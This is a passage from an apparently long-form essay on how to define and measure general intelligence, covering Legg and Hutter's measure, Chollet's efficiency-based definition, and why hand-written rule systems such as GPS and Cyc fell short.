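In a toy case with only three environments, whose *K* is 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 2⁻² = 0.25, 2⁻³ = 0.125 and 2⁻⁴ = 0.0625. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.6 in all three. Their scores are:

Specialist: 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0 + 0.0625 × 0 = 0.25

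Generalist: 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.6 + 0.0625 × 0.6 = 0.2625

The generalist wins narrowly, although it is worse at the task that carries the most weight.

On the full measure, Deep Blue scores very low. It does extremely well at chess, but chess has little weight because describing it takes a fairly long program, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. A very crude learner scores higher by keeping a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and nine times out of ten repeating whatever has worked best. It would play terrible chess, but it can exploit some regularity in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter think this is the right result. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

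The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier and that no computer can run. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen, giving more weight to simpler ones. It works out how each might unfold and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

How people would rank is less clear. Legg and Hutter expect them to do well in extremely simple environments but don't know how they would do in complicated ones, because much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from human senses. People might be only moderately intelligent by this definition, and Legg and Hutter even wonder whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

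### A ranking that depends on the language

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a second programming language has a built-in command for the first environment in the toy case, so that environment's *K* falls from 2 to 1 and its weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The other two weights stay the same. The specialist now scores 0.5 and overtakes the generalist, which scores 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 0.4125, even though neither agent has changed.

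The choice of programming language can greatly change scores on Legg and Hutter's measure. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator program of fixed length, so switching languages changes *K* by at most a constant. Computer scientists can often ignore that constant because it is tiny compared with a *K* of millions of bits. But Legg and Hutter put *K* in an exponent, so if the translator is 10 bits long, the switch can multiply or divide a weight by as much as 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. It could therefore raise one agent's score a thousandfold and cut another's by the same factor. The order of two agents is certain to stay the same only if one scores about a million times as much as the other.

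Legg and Hutter knew that changing the language could change the ranking, but they expected this to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the languages were simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of language could matter. In one environment they describe, one first action brings the maximum reward for ever and any other brings none. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, every agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever they can do in other environments. With a suitable language, an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum, and AIXI can score close to the minimum. They conclude that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

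Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the languages behind these results are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to say which languages are natural. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard language only moves the problem to the choice of the standard.

Other critics object to the preference for simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a *K* above 100, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with a *K* of 100 or less. An agent could therefore be helpless in nearly every environment and still score well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, there is no obvious reason to use the weights 2^(−*K*) rather than others.

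A more basic problem is that no program can compute *K* in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a given result, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those run for ever, and there is no general method for identifying them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes it hard to build a practical test. One possible approach is to generate a large sample of environments at random, try the agent in each and weight each result by the length of the program that generated the environment.

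Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern. If they defined it as one that passes a particular set of tests, somebody could construct a sequence that follows a rule and still passes. AI benchmarks have the same weakness, since companies can train their systems to pass them. This is a good defence of an ideal that nobody can measure exactly, but it doesn't answer Leike and Hutter's objection that each language gives a different ideal.

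### No free lunch

The problem with languages is one case of a more general problem. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, any two methods of searching for good solutions perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The same holds for methods of learning.

For example, suppose a learner sees the first three of four yes-or-no answers and has to guess the last. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible lists of answers. Whatever the first three answers are, exactly two lists begin with them, one ending in yes and the other in no, so any guess is right for one list and wrong for the other. Every learner is therefore right for 8 of the 16 lists, whether it expects patterns to continue, expects them to break or always says yes.

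Learning can work only if some lists of observations are more likely than others and the learner's assumptions favour the likely ones. If the lists record whether the sun rose, a learner that expects patterns to continue will do very well. In a world where patterns usually broke, the same learner would do worse than a coin toss. Even a very clever learner needs such assumptions, because they determine what counts as the right lesson from the evidence.

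Some critics argue that the theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it counts all problems equally and their measure does not. They are right, but their measure is therefore universal only in covering every computable environment. It still assumes that some environments matter more than others, and which ones matter more depends partly on the choice of language.

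The theorem rules out a learner that does better than all others when every possible problem counts equally. Human-like general intelligence is still possible because the problems people face come from a world with stable physical laws, solid objects and other people, not from a random selection of all possible problems. A learner whose assumptions fit that world can use them in farming, medicine and engineering.

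Chollet argues that people are born with assumptions of this kind. They expect objects to hold together and to go on existing when out of sight, they expect some things to have goals, and they have a basic sense of small numbers and of space. He thinks these inborn assumptions are the source of general intelligence rather than a limit on it. A child without any expectations would be unable to learn from watching a ball roll behind a sofa.

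### Getting by with limited resources

AIXI has to learn about its environment, but it has unlimited time to compute. Pei Wang, an AI researcher who has worked with Goertzel on the foundations of AGI, would not call that intelligence. Legg and Hutter quote his 1995 definition of intelligence as the ability of an information-processing agent "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such an agent has not learned enough to be sure what to do, and it lacks the time or memory to consider everything that might matter.

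The tic-tac-toe program that never loses has all the knowledge and time it needs, so by Wang's definition its play involves no intelligence. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible by another definition, lacks knowledge but has unlimited resources, so it doesn't qualify either.

Legg and Hutter think including limited resources in the definition is either superfluous or wrong. It is superfluous if every real system has limited resources anyway. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to call the machines built with it unintelligent just because they had computing power to spare. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

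Wang's definition makes coping with a shortage part of intelligence. The rat example works against a definition that divides ability by brain size, which Wang's does not do. Legg and Hutter come close to his view when they discuss learning speed. They write that solving a problem in the very long run might not take much intelligence, because trying a vast number of possible solutions could eventually work. A computer with unlimited power could try them all in an instant, and it is hard to see why that should take any more intelligence. Still, their argument shows that efficiency and ability are worth measuring separately, since an inefficient system that can solve a problem may be more useful than an efficient one that can't.

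According to Legg and Hutter, Goertzel described intelligence in 2006 as "achieving complex goals in complex environments". The version of his definition that MIRI quotes in 2013 adds "using limited computational resources". MIRI itself describes general intelligence in a similar way, as "efficient cross-domain optimization", a phrase from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Optimization here means steering events towards an outcome that the system prefers, such as a won game, a cured patient or a finished bridge.

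"Cross-domain" is the important part of this definition. AlphaGo can win at Go only by choosing legal moves. A system that worked across domains might also learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse when they are tired, and that a phone call can wake someone at night. It could then weaken its opponent's play by calling at three in the morning, a plan that depends on knowing about both telephones and sleep. Achieving a goal in the real world often requires combining knowledge from seemingly unrelated fields, which a collection of separate single-purpose programs would struggle to do.

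### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Wang and Goertzel focus on how a system copes when computing power is short, while Chollet focuses on how much information it needs. He says developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. For example, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat top human players after 45,000 years of play, so its victories are weak evidence of how well it learns. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", where priors are whatever the learner knows before it starts the task.

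In simplified form, his measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The top of the fraction is large when doing the task well means going far beyond what worked in training. The bottom is large when the learner needed a lot of information, whether it started with it or acquired it along the way. The full formula also weights each task by the skill it requires and by how valuable that skill is. It averages over the courses of training a learner might take, and a course that does not lead to the required skill adds nothing to the score.

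Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with numbers labeled true or false. A learner sees that −0.75 is false and 0.15 is true. One of the simplest rules that fit is "positive numbers are true", but this rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is true. A program that stored the earlier examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have labeled −0.1 correctly, because it is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. That program is longer, and some of what it stores would have seemed useless during training.

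This example puts him at odds with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. He argues that the simplest behaviour that worked in the past may leave out what the future requires. A ten-year-old who had learned only how to get the most sweets would be badly educated, even though that policy had worked perfectly so far. The two positions are less opposed than they look, because preferring simple explanations of the world doesn't commit anyone to the simplest way of collecting rewards in it.

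Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by program length. Let *S* be the shortest program that does the task well enough, and let *K*(*S* | *X*) be the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when *X* is already available. The three quantities are then:

Priors: *P* = [ *K*(*S*) − *K*(*S* | *L*₀) ] / *K*(*S*)

Experience: *E* = Σ [ *K*(*S* | *L*ₜ) − *K*(*S* | *L*ₜ, *d*ₜ) ] / *K*(*S*)

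Generalization difficulty: *D* = *K*(*S* | *T*, *L*₀) / *K*(*S*)

*L*₀ is the learner before training, *L*ₜ is the learner at step *t*, and *d*ₜ is the data it receives at that step. *T* is the shortest program that would have performed perfectly during training. *P* is therefore the share of the solution that the learner starts with, and *D* is the share still missing given both *T* and the untrained learner. *E* adds up the relevant new information available at each step. Information the learner fails to absorb counts again if it reappears, so *E* can be greater than 1.

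Suppose two learners take the same course of 100 lessons and end up equally skilled. The fast learner has absorbed everything after 10 lessons, so the other 90 add nothing to its experience. The slow learner needs all 100. With made-up values for the three quantities, and a third system whose programmers supplied most of the solution, the scores for this one task are:

| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
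|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.3 |
| Mostly pre-programmed system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 / 1.0 = 0.05 |

The slow learner gets half the fast learner's score because it needed twice as much information, though a test of skill at the end of the course would not distinguish them. The pre-programmed system scores low because its programmers had left it almost nothing to work out, even though it used no more information in total than the fast learner.

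Chollet differs most from Legg and Hutter on this point. They say plainly that they don't care how a system works inside. If an impossibly large table of ready-made answers did well across a huge range of environments, they would count it as highly intelligent. Chollet would score the same table near zero, because someone else had already worked out the answers. Legg and Hutter's measure is the better guide for a buyer who only wants a machine that performs well, while Chollet's is more useful for predicting how the machine will handle a problem that isn't in the table.

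People also start with some knowledge, which evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Chollet counts this knowledge as priors and thinks people share most of it, such as the expectation that objects persist, with other animals. DNA can encode only knowledge that has mattered for survival and stayed true for a very long time, which rules out innate knowledge of algebra or driving.

Because priors are so hard to quantify, Chollet recommends comparing only systems that start with similar priors, can learn the same range of tasks and can reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience on average. He mentions that the comparison could also include computing time, energy and risk. For example, a robot that learned to cross the road by being run over might need very few lessons, but each one would damage it.

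### Objections to Chollet's measure

Generalization difficulty also depends on the choice of programming language. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, considers a task for which this fraction has a numerator of 1 bit and a denominator of 100 bits, giving a difficulty of 1/100. In another language, every program might be a million bits longer, which would make the fraction 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1. The same task would then be rated as requiring almost as much generalization as possible, instead of hardly any. A sensible choice of language would avoid such an extreme case, but it would not make the number objective.

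Gurevich adds that no program can compute these quantities or even approximate them to within a fixed error, and that Chollet proves no theorems about them. Gurevich doesn't think this matters much, because the mathematics serves mainly as motivation. This seems right, since we can see without computing program lengths that a person who learns a board game in an afternoon has used less experience than a program that needed millions of games. Chollet says that his definition is not the only valid one and that he wants it to be useful.

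Gurevich also asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, what he thought. Valiant replied that Chollet had a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to. He doubts that any model of intelligence fits such a broad concept well. Gurevich similarly doubts that intelligence can be reduced to efficient learning, though he finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Both doubts are fair if the aim is to capture everything people mean by "intelligence". They are weaker objections to a definition of general intelligence, because people can observe and compare the ability to learn unfamiliar skills.

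Researchers apply the definition through ARC, a series of tests Chollet designed using unfamiliar puzzles. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats an ARC score as a measure of intelligence, but less of a problem for the definition, which would apply just as well to learning a language or a trade. The paper also finds a gap in the definition, which leaves open whether a system must be able to set its own goals or only do well at tasks people give it.

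Chollet's measure also depends on which tasks the examiner includes and how much value each one gets. He accepts this, and holds that general intelligence has no meaning apart from some range of tasks, and that the only range researchers can currently assess meaningfully is the one that matters to people. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on a single absolute scale. But he allows that a machine might one day learn more efficiently than people, or learn things people can't.

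### What the human level adds

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, has a simpler working definition. It counts a system as an AGI if it can acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Humans are the benchmark for both the range of skills and the efficiency of learning. A system that could learn all the same skills, but more slowly, would therefore not qualify, even though its range would not be narrow.

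General intelligence therefore means the ability to achieve goals or acquire skills across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. All the definitions in this section include some version of that ability, though they disagree about whether to count computing power, prior knowledge or the amount of practice. Human performance is a useful reference point and the best-known example of general intelligence, but it is not what "general" means. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't include human performance, and Chollet uses it because he thinks researchers have to start from the tasks they know.

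## Why hand-written rules did not produce general intelligence

Most early AI researchers chose Friedberg's option of describing intelligent activities exactly enough to dictate them to a machine. Chollet writes that they widely expected to solve the problem of intelligence by encoding human skills as formal rules and human knowledge in databases. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often left out learning. Even McCarthy, who wanted machines that could do tasks nobody had prepared them for, thought they would come from better knowledge bases.

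Writing rules by hand was a reasonable plan at the time. Programs that followed such rules were already proving theorems and solving algebra problems, which people find hard, so the things people find easy seemed likely to follow. In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon claimed that manipulating symbols was necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. A symbol here is a token with a definite meaning, such as "cat" or "mat", which a program combines with other tokens according to rules.

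### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. They wanted to separate the method of solving problems from the facts about any particular problem, so that one program could work on many kinds of problems.

An old puzzle shows how the method works. A monkey is standing by the door of a room. Some bananas hang from the ceiling in the middle, out of reach, and there is a box by the window. The programmer describes this starting state and the goal, which is for the monkey to have the bananas, and then lists the possible actions:

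| Action | What has to be true first | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Walk somewhere | The monkey is on the floor | The monkey's position |
| Push the box somewhere | The monkey is on the floor next to the box | The position of the monkey and the box |
| Climb the box | The monkey is on the floor next to the box | The monkey's height |
| Grab the bananas | The monkey is on the box, under the bananas | Who has the bananas |

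GPS then works backwards from the goal:

1. It compares the current state with the goal. The difference is that the monkey doesn't have the bananas, and the action that removes this difference is grabbing them.
2. The monkey can't grab them yet, because the box is in the wrong place and the monkey is on the floor. Moving the box becomes a subgoal, and the action for that is pushing.
3. The monkey can't push the box from the door. Getting to the box becomes another subgoal, and the action for that is walking, which is possible straight away.
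4. The monkey walks to the window, pushes the box to the middle, climbs it and grabs the bananas.

The programmer also has to rank the differences so that GPS tackles the more difficult ones first. If GPS dealt with the monkey's height before the position of the box, the monkey would climb the box by the window and be stuck there, because the list has no action for climbing down.

The same procedure can solve an algebra problem if the programmer replaces the monkey and the box with equations and the actions with rules for rearranging them. The method is general, but it needs a description of the problem. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)* describes GPS as an attempt at a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area when given knowledge about that area. A person who saw a stick in the corner might think of knocking the bananas down with it, but GPS could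 not unless somebody added the stick and an action for swinging it to the description. The programmer had already done the clever part of the puzzle, noticing that a box can serve as a ladder, by writing "climb the box".

GPS was still an important achievement, partly because its makers also meant it as a theory of how people think. *The Problems with Problem Solving* (2012) calls their approach a major scientific breakthrough but says it eventually led research on problem solving to an impasse. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his career working on what had kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind. Newell (1983) observed in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* that the field largely advanced by tackling one task after another.

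### Combinatorial explosion

A program that can't tell good actions from bad ones has to try them all. If it has *b* choices at each step and a solution takes *d* steps, the number of possible sequences is *b*ᵈ. With 10 choices and 20 steps, that makes:

10²⁰ = 100,000,000,000,000,000,000

A program that looks 20 steps ahead, with ten options at each step, has 10^20 possible sequences to check. A computer that checked a billion sequences per second would need more than 3,000 years. Each extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster could search only 23 steps ahead in the same time. Computer scientists call this growth a combinatorial explosion.

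Knowledge about the problem can greatly shrink the search. If a rule of thumb eliminates eight of the ten choices at each step, 2²⁰ sequences remain, or about a million. Good subgoals help even more. If somebody knows three states that divide the solution into four stretches of five steps, the program can search each stretch separately, which takes only 4 × 10⁵ = 400,000 sequences. This is why the subgoals in GPS were a good idea. But somebody has to know which choices to ignore or which states to aim for, and outside puzzles and games, programmers usually didn't know this.

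### The frame problem

Programmers also struggled to describe what a single action does. Suppose a program contains two rules: after somebody paints an object, it has the new colour, and after somebody moves an object, it is in the new place. A red chair is in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The program can prove that the chair is now in the garden, but not that it is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving a chair changes its colour.

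John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 and called it the frame problem. A programmer can add a rule that moving an object does not change its colour, and another that painting it does not change its position. But most actions leave most properties unchanged, so a program with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *M* × *N* of these rules. A household robot with 200 actions and 5,000 properties to track would need nearly a million, most of them trivial, such as a rule that opening the fridge does not change the day of the week.

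It would be much better to write one rule for all of them. *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) states this rule as "Generally, things remain as they were". Ordinary logic can't express it, because a new fact never cancels an old conclusion there. If the movers dropped the chair into green paint, the program should withdraw its conclusion that the chair is blue once it is given that fact. Researchers therefore developed "nonmonotonic" logics, in which conclusions hold by default until something contradicts them. In circumscription, McCarthy's version, the program assumes that there are as few exceptions as possible.

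Expressing in logic the rule that things remain as they were unless something changes them turned out to be harder than it sounds. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott of Yale published a simple counterexample, in which somebody loads a gun, waits and then fires it at a man called Fred. The common-sense conclusion is that Fred dies, but the logic also allowed a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and Fred survived. Each story contains one exception to the rule, so counting exceptions doesn't show which story is right.

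Later logics handle this case and many harder ones, such as actions that overlap in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved. The remaining dispute is about relevance, or what a program should take into account at all.

Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It has to update the cup's location in its database, but not the room temperature or the date. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. A robot with a database as large as a person's knowledge can't re-examine every entry each time it moves its arm. Most programs update only the facts an action was meant to change, so they may still list the spoon as being in the cupboard.

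Programmers could try to write down which facts are relevant to which action, but relevance depends on what the robot is doing. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf where the cup stood is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. The robot therefore needs rules for recognizing its situation, and those rules have to pick out the situation's relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this led to a regress, in which recognizing each context requires recognizing a broader one.

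The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no fact can be ruled out as irrelevant in advance. Fast computers don't remove this difficulty. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to realize that those are the things to look up. McDermott replied that a robot doesn't need a perfect method, because people also overlook consequences, as beginners at chess do. Fodor agreed that people take shortcuts, but answered that a programmer still wouldn't know which shortcuts to write.

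McDermott's reply shows that the problem isn't a proof of impossibility, but it is less helpful to someone who has to write the program. Rule-based AI had its successes in settings such as chess or tabletop worlds of toy blocks, where the set of facts that might matter was small and known beforehand.

### Expert systems

Some researchers responded by giving up on breadth and building expert systems, which apply the rules of one specialist field to individual cases. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s, recommended treatments for bacterial infections. It had several hundred rules of the form "if the bacterium has a certain shape and reaction to a dye, and the patient's defences are weak, then there is moderately good evidence that the bacterium belongs to a certain species".

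The builders of rule-based systems got the rules by interviewing experts, which was slow. Experts could say what they would do in a particular case much more easily than they could give the rule behind it. When they did give a rule, it often failed on the next case, and they would mention an exception they had not thought of earlier.

The rules also interfered with one another. Many systems gave each rule a number to show how certain it was. *CYC* (1995), by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, describes how builders ended up adjusting the fourth and fifth decimal places to make one rule slightly outweigh another. Nobody knew the real probabilities that precisely, and the scheme became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

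Even a good expert system lacked the everyday knowledge that its users took for granted. A medical program had rules about infections but no general knowledge of what a patient was, so it couldn't detect when a question made no sense. Lenat concluded that AI needed an expert system covering everything that specialists and ordinary people already know.

### Cyc

Lenat began that system, Cyc, in 1984. By his account it was supposed to contain the things that are too obvious to print, even in books for children. His examples include:

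- People can't eat while they are asleep.
- Someone's nose is normally visible, but their heart is not.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

Cyc's staff wrote these in a formal language based on logic. In standard notation, the one about eating could look like this:

∀*x* ∀*t*: Person(*x*) ∧ Eating(*x*, *t*) → Awake(*x*, *t*)

It means that for every *x* and every time *t*, if *x* is a person and is eating at *t*, then *x* is awake at *t*. The language has to be quite rich, because ordinary sentences hide large differences in meaning. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike, as Lenat and Marcus (2023) point out in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, but all Swedes share one king and they don't share one mother. Logic separates the two by the order of the symbols ∃ ("there is") and ∀ ("for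 every"):

∃*x* ∀*y*: King(*x*, *y*)  (there is one *x* who is king of every Swede *y*)

∀*y* ∃*x*: Mother(*x*, *y*)  (for every Swede *y*, there is some *x* who is the mother of *y*)

Almost all of these statements have exceptions. You can see a heart during surgery, and you can't see a nose in the dark. Lenat's team eventually attached each assertion to one or more contexts with their own assumptions, including fictional contexts in which vampires exist. They made most assertions true only by default and replaced the certainty numbers with statements such as "*A* is less likely than *B*". When assertions conflicted, Cyc weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion.

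Lenat wanted Cyc to read and learn for itself eventually, but he thought that a program needed common sense to do either. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to tell who is meant. A machine therefore couldn't get common sense from reading unless it already had some. Lenat proposed to "prime the pump" by writing about a million assertions by hand, after which Cyc would start collecting knowledge through reading and machine learning in the mid-1990s. He recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

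In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By 1995 his team had spent 100 person-years writing about a million assertions. According to Liu's *Cyc*, the project eventually took $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades to reach 30 million rules, with no evidence of general intelligence. Liu's longer account, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), adds that Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came.

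These figures allow a rough check of whether Cyc ever began to learn mostly by itself. The first million assertions took 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The next 29 million took about 1,900 person-years, or about 15,000 per person-year. If Cyc had begun to learn mostly by itself, output per person should have risen far more. The comparison is crude because the two totals may not count the same things, and Lenat himself called the exact number of assertions a red herring. One general rule that most professions don't overlap, for example, made it unnecessary to write nearly a million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". Still, neither Lenat's claims nor Liu's figures show any sign that Cyc reached that point.

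Cyc could do some useful things. One prototype checked personnel databases for violations of common sense, such as an employee hired before birth or listed as their own emergency contact. Another application retrieved pictures by reasoning about their captions. Later the company behind Cyc worked with banks, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reports that the system found a possible case of insider dealing. An organizational chart showed two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc contained the knowledge that people who sit next to each other know each other. But for each new customer, staff still had to interview experts and go through documents. Two decades after Lenat had hoped to hand that work to the machine, people were still doing much of it.

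The company's secrecy makes Cyc harder to judge, since outsiders could rarely test it. The software developer Stephen Wolfram never managed to use it. He nevertheless calls it "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), and thinks it showed the importance of going beyond logic alone. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. That effort makes Cyc valuable as evidence, because the idea's failure can't be blamed on a lack of trying.

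### The case for hand-built knowledge

Lenat and Marcus published their defence of Cyc's approach in July 2023. They list 16 abilities a trustworthy general AI should have, and put explanation first. A system that reasons from written assertions can show every step of an argument and where each piece of knowledge came from, so people can find and correct mistakes. The language models of the time could not do this reliably. One doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of an answer and got a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist.

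Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that reasoning is much too slow in a logical language that can express anything people can say in English. Most symbolic systems therefore use a simpler language that leaves out part of the meaning. They say that Cyc's developers found ways to make it reason in a rich language in real time. In an earlier account, Lenat says that one tradeoff was giving up any guarantee that Cyc would find every conclusion that follows from its knowledge.

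They recommend combining the two approaches. This is a strong argument for using explicit knowledge where errors can do serious harm and people must check the reasoning, such as in medicine, but a much weaker one that hand-written knowledge can produce general intelligence. A system that explains every answer perfectly may still be unable to answer questions about a subject its programmers never covered.

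### Knowing more than people can tell

Lenat's team dealt mostly with knowledge that people could state when asked. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people also know things they can't put into words, and he called this knowledge tacit. For example, you can recognize a friend in a crowd, but you can't describe the face well enough for a stranger to recognize it.

Riding a bicycle is another of Polanyi's examples. When a bicycle tips to one side, the rider steers into the fall, and the sideways push of the turn rights it. In a simplified model, the turn that balances a lean of angle *θ* at speed *v* has radius *r*, where:

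1/*r* = *g* · tan *θ* / *v*²

and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not stop a beginner from falling off. But a physicist can work it out, and an engineer can then build it into a robot. Tacit knowledge is therefore not always impossible to program. The person who has the skill can't dictate it, so somebody has to discover the rule in another way. This worked quite well for balance, but nobody found a comparably short formula for recognizing a face or a cat.

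In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers or do well on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This reversal of the expected order of difficulty became known as Moravec's paradox. For example, computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but did not match people at marking out each cat in a photograph until the 2010s (Erdil, 2024, *Moravec's paradox and its implications*).

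Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec argued that it seems difficult only because people have had little time to get good at it.

Erdil thinks this is partly right, but that a skill's age can't fully explain the difficulty. Communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that to be hard for computers, a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival or reproduction. Evolution can't have written such a skill into the brain directly, because the human genome has only about 3 billion letters, far too few to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. Instead, evolution must mostly have improved the brain's structure and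 way of learning. Erdil also suggests that people underestimate the difficulty of tasks like walking across a room because almost everyone does them about equally well.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers usually discuss only the ones they find interesting. They leave out tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. This makes the remaining tasks look like evidence of a law. He also thinks the paradox has made people overconfident in their predictions. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until it improved dramatically around 2012.

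These are good reasons not to use the paradox as a forecast, but they don't cast doubt on the record of which tasks people managed to program by hand. A simpler idea than evolution explains most of that record, including Narayanan's own examples. People could program a task when somebody could state how to do it. Anyone can explain how to average the brightness of a picture or multiply two numbers, so both were easy to program, although only one is easy to do in your head. Nobody could explain how to see a cat or predict share prices. The idea doesn't cover tasks such as trying every possible route between a hundred cities, where the method is easy to state but the combinatorial explosion makes it take too long.

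### Dreyfus and the systems that learned

Dreyfus had been making a broader version of this argument since the 1960s. He thought AI researchers had adopted an old philosophical mistake, the belief that the mind works by applying formal rules to separate pieces of information. He argued that skilled people rely mostly on a feel for the situation rather than on rules, and that this feel comes from experience, from having a body and from caring about how things turn out. Writing more rules would therefore not bring a machine any closer to what they do.

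Many researchers disliked Dreyfus, and he sometimes gave them reason to. He had scorned chess programs, and in 1967 he lost to one. But the loss had little to do with his main point, since the rules of chess determine in advance which facts can matter. Dreyfus also criticized work that was closer to his own views. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted to their surroundings instead of consulting a stored description of the world. Dreyfus answered that they "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem.

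Systems that learn from data have supported one half of Dreyfus's critique and weakened the other. He was right that people would not produce flexible intelligence by writing down what they know. The image classifiers of the 2010s succeeded without anyone describing what a cat looks like, and nobody gives a language model a list of which facts are relevant to which conversation. But these systems run on ordinary digital computers, and language models learned to use language from text, without a body or anything at stake, so readers who thought Dreyfus had shown that computers could never do such things were wrong.

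Lenat was also wrong about how to break his circle. He wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together could not settle what "they" means in the sentence about the police. Language models learn by predicting words, and they now usually get such sentences right, including newly written ones. Books don't state that people have to be awake to eat, so a person looking for facts to copy would not find it there. But characters in books wake up before they have breakfast, and a training procedure can pick up that pattern from millions of examples.

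### Which explanation fits best

Combinatorial explosion is the most certain of the explanations, because it is simple arithmetic, but it explains the least. It can't be the main reason rule-based programs failed to recognize a chair, since their programmers had no adequate description of a chair to give them. Programmers did have a good description of chess, and Deep Blue became world-class at it despite the combinatorial explosion.

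The quantity of common sense explains more of the failure. Lenat's estimate of the labour was about right, but Cyc ended up with 120 times as many rules as his minimum estimate and still wasn't finished. Even 300 million rules would probably not have been enough, because Cyc's staff would have had to keep writing new rules for new situations.

The evidence that programs failed because they couldn't judge what was relevant is less direct. Rule-based programs did well in areas where people could list everything that might matter and badly elsewhere, as Dreyfus and Fodor would expect. But those areas also require less knowledge and less searching, so these results don't distinguish this explanation from the others.

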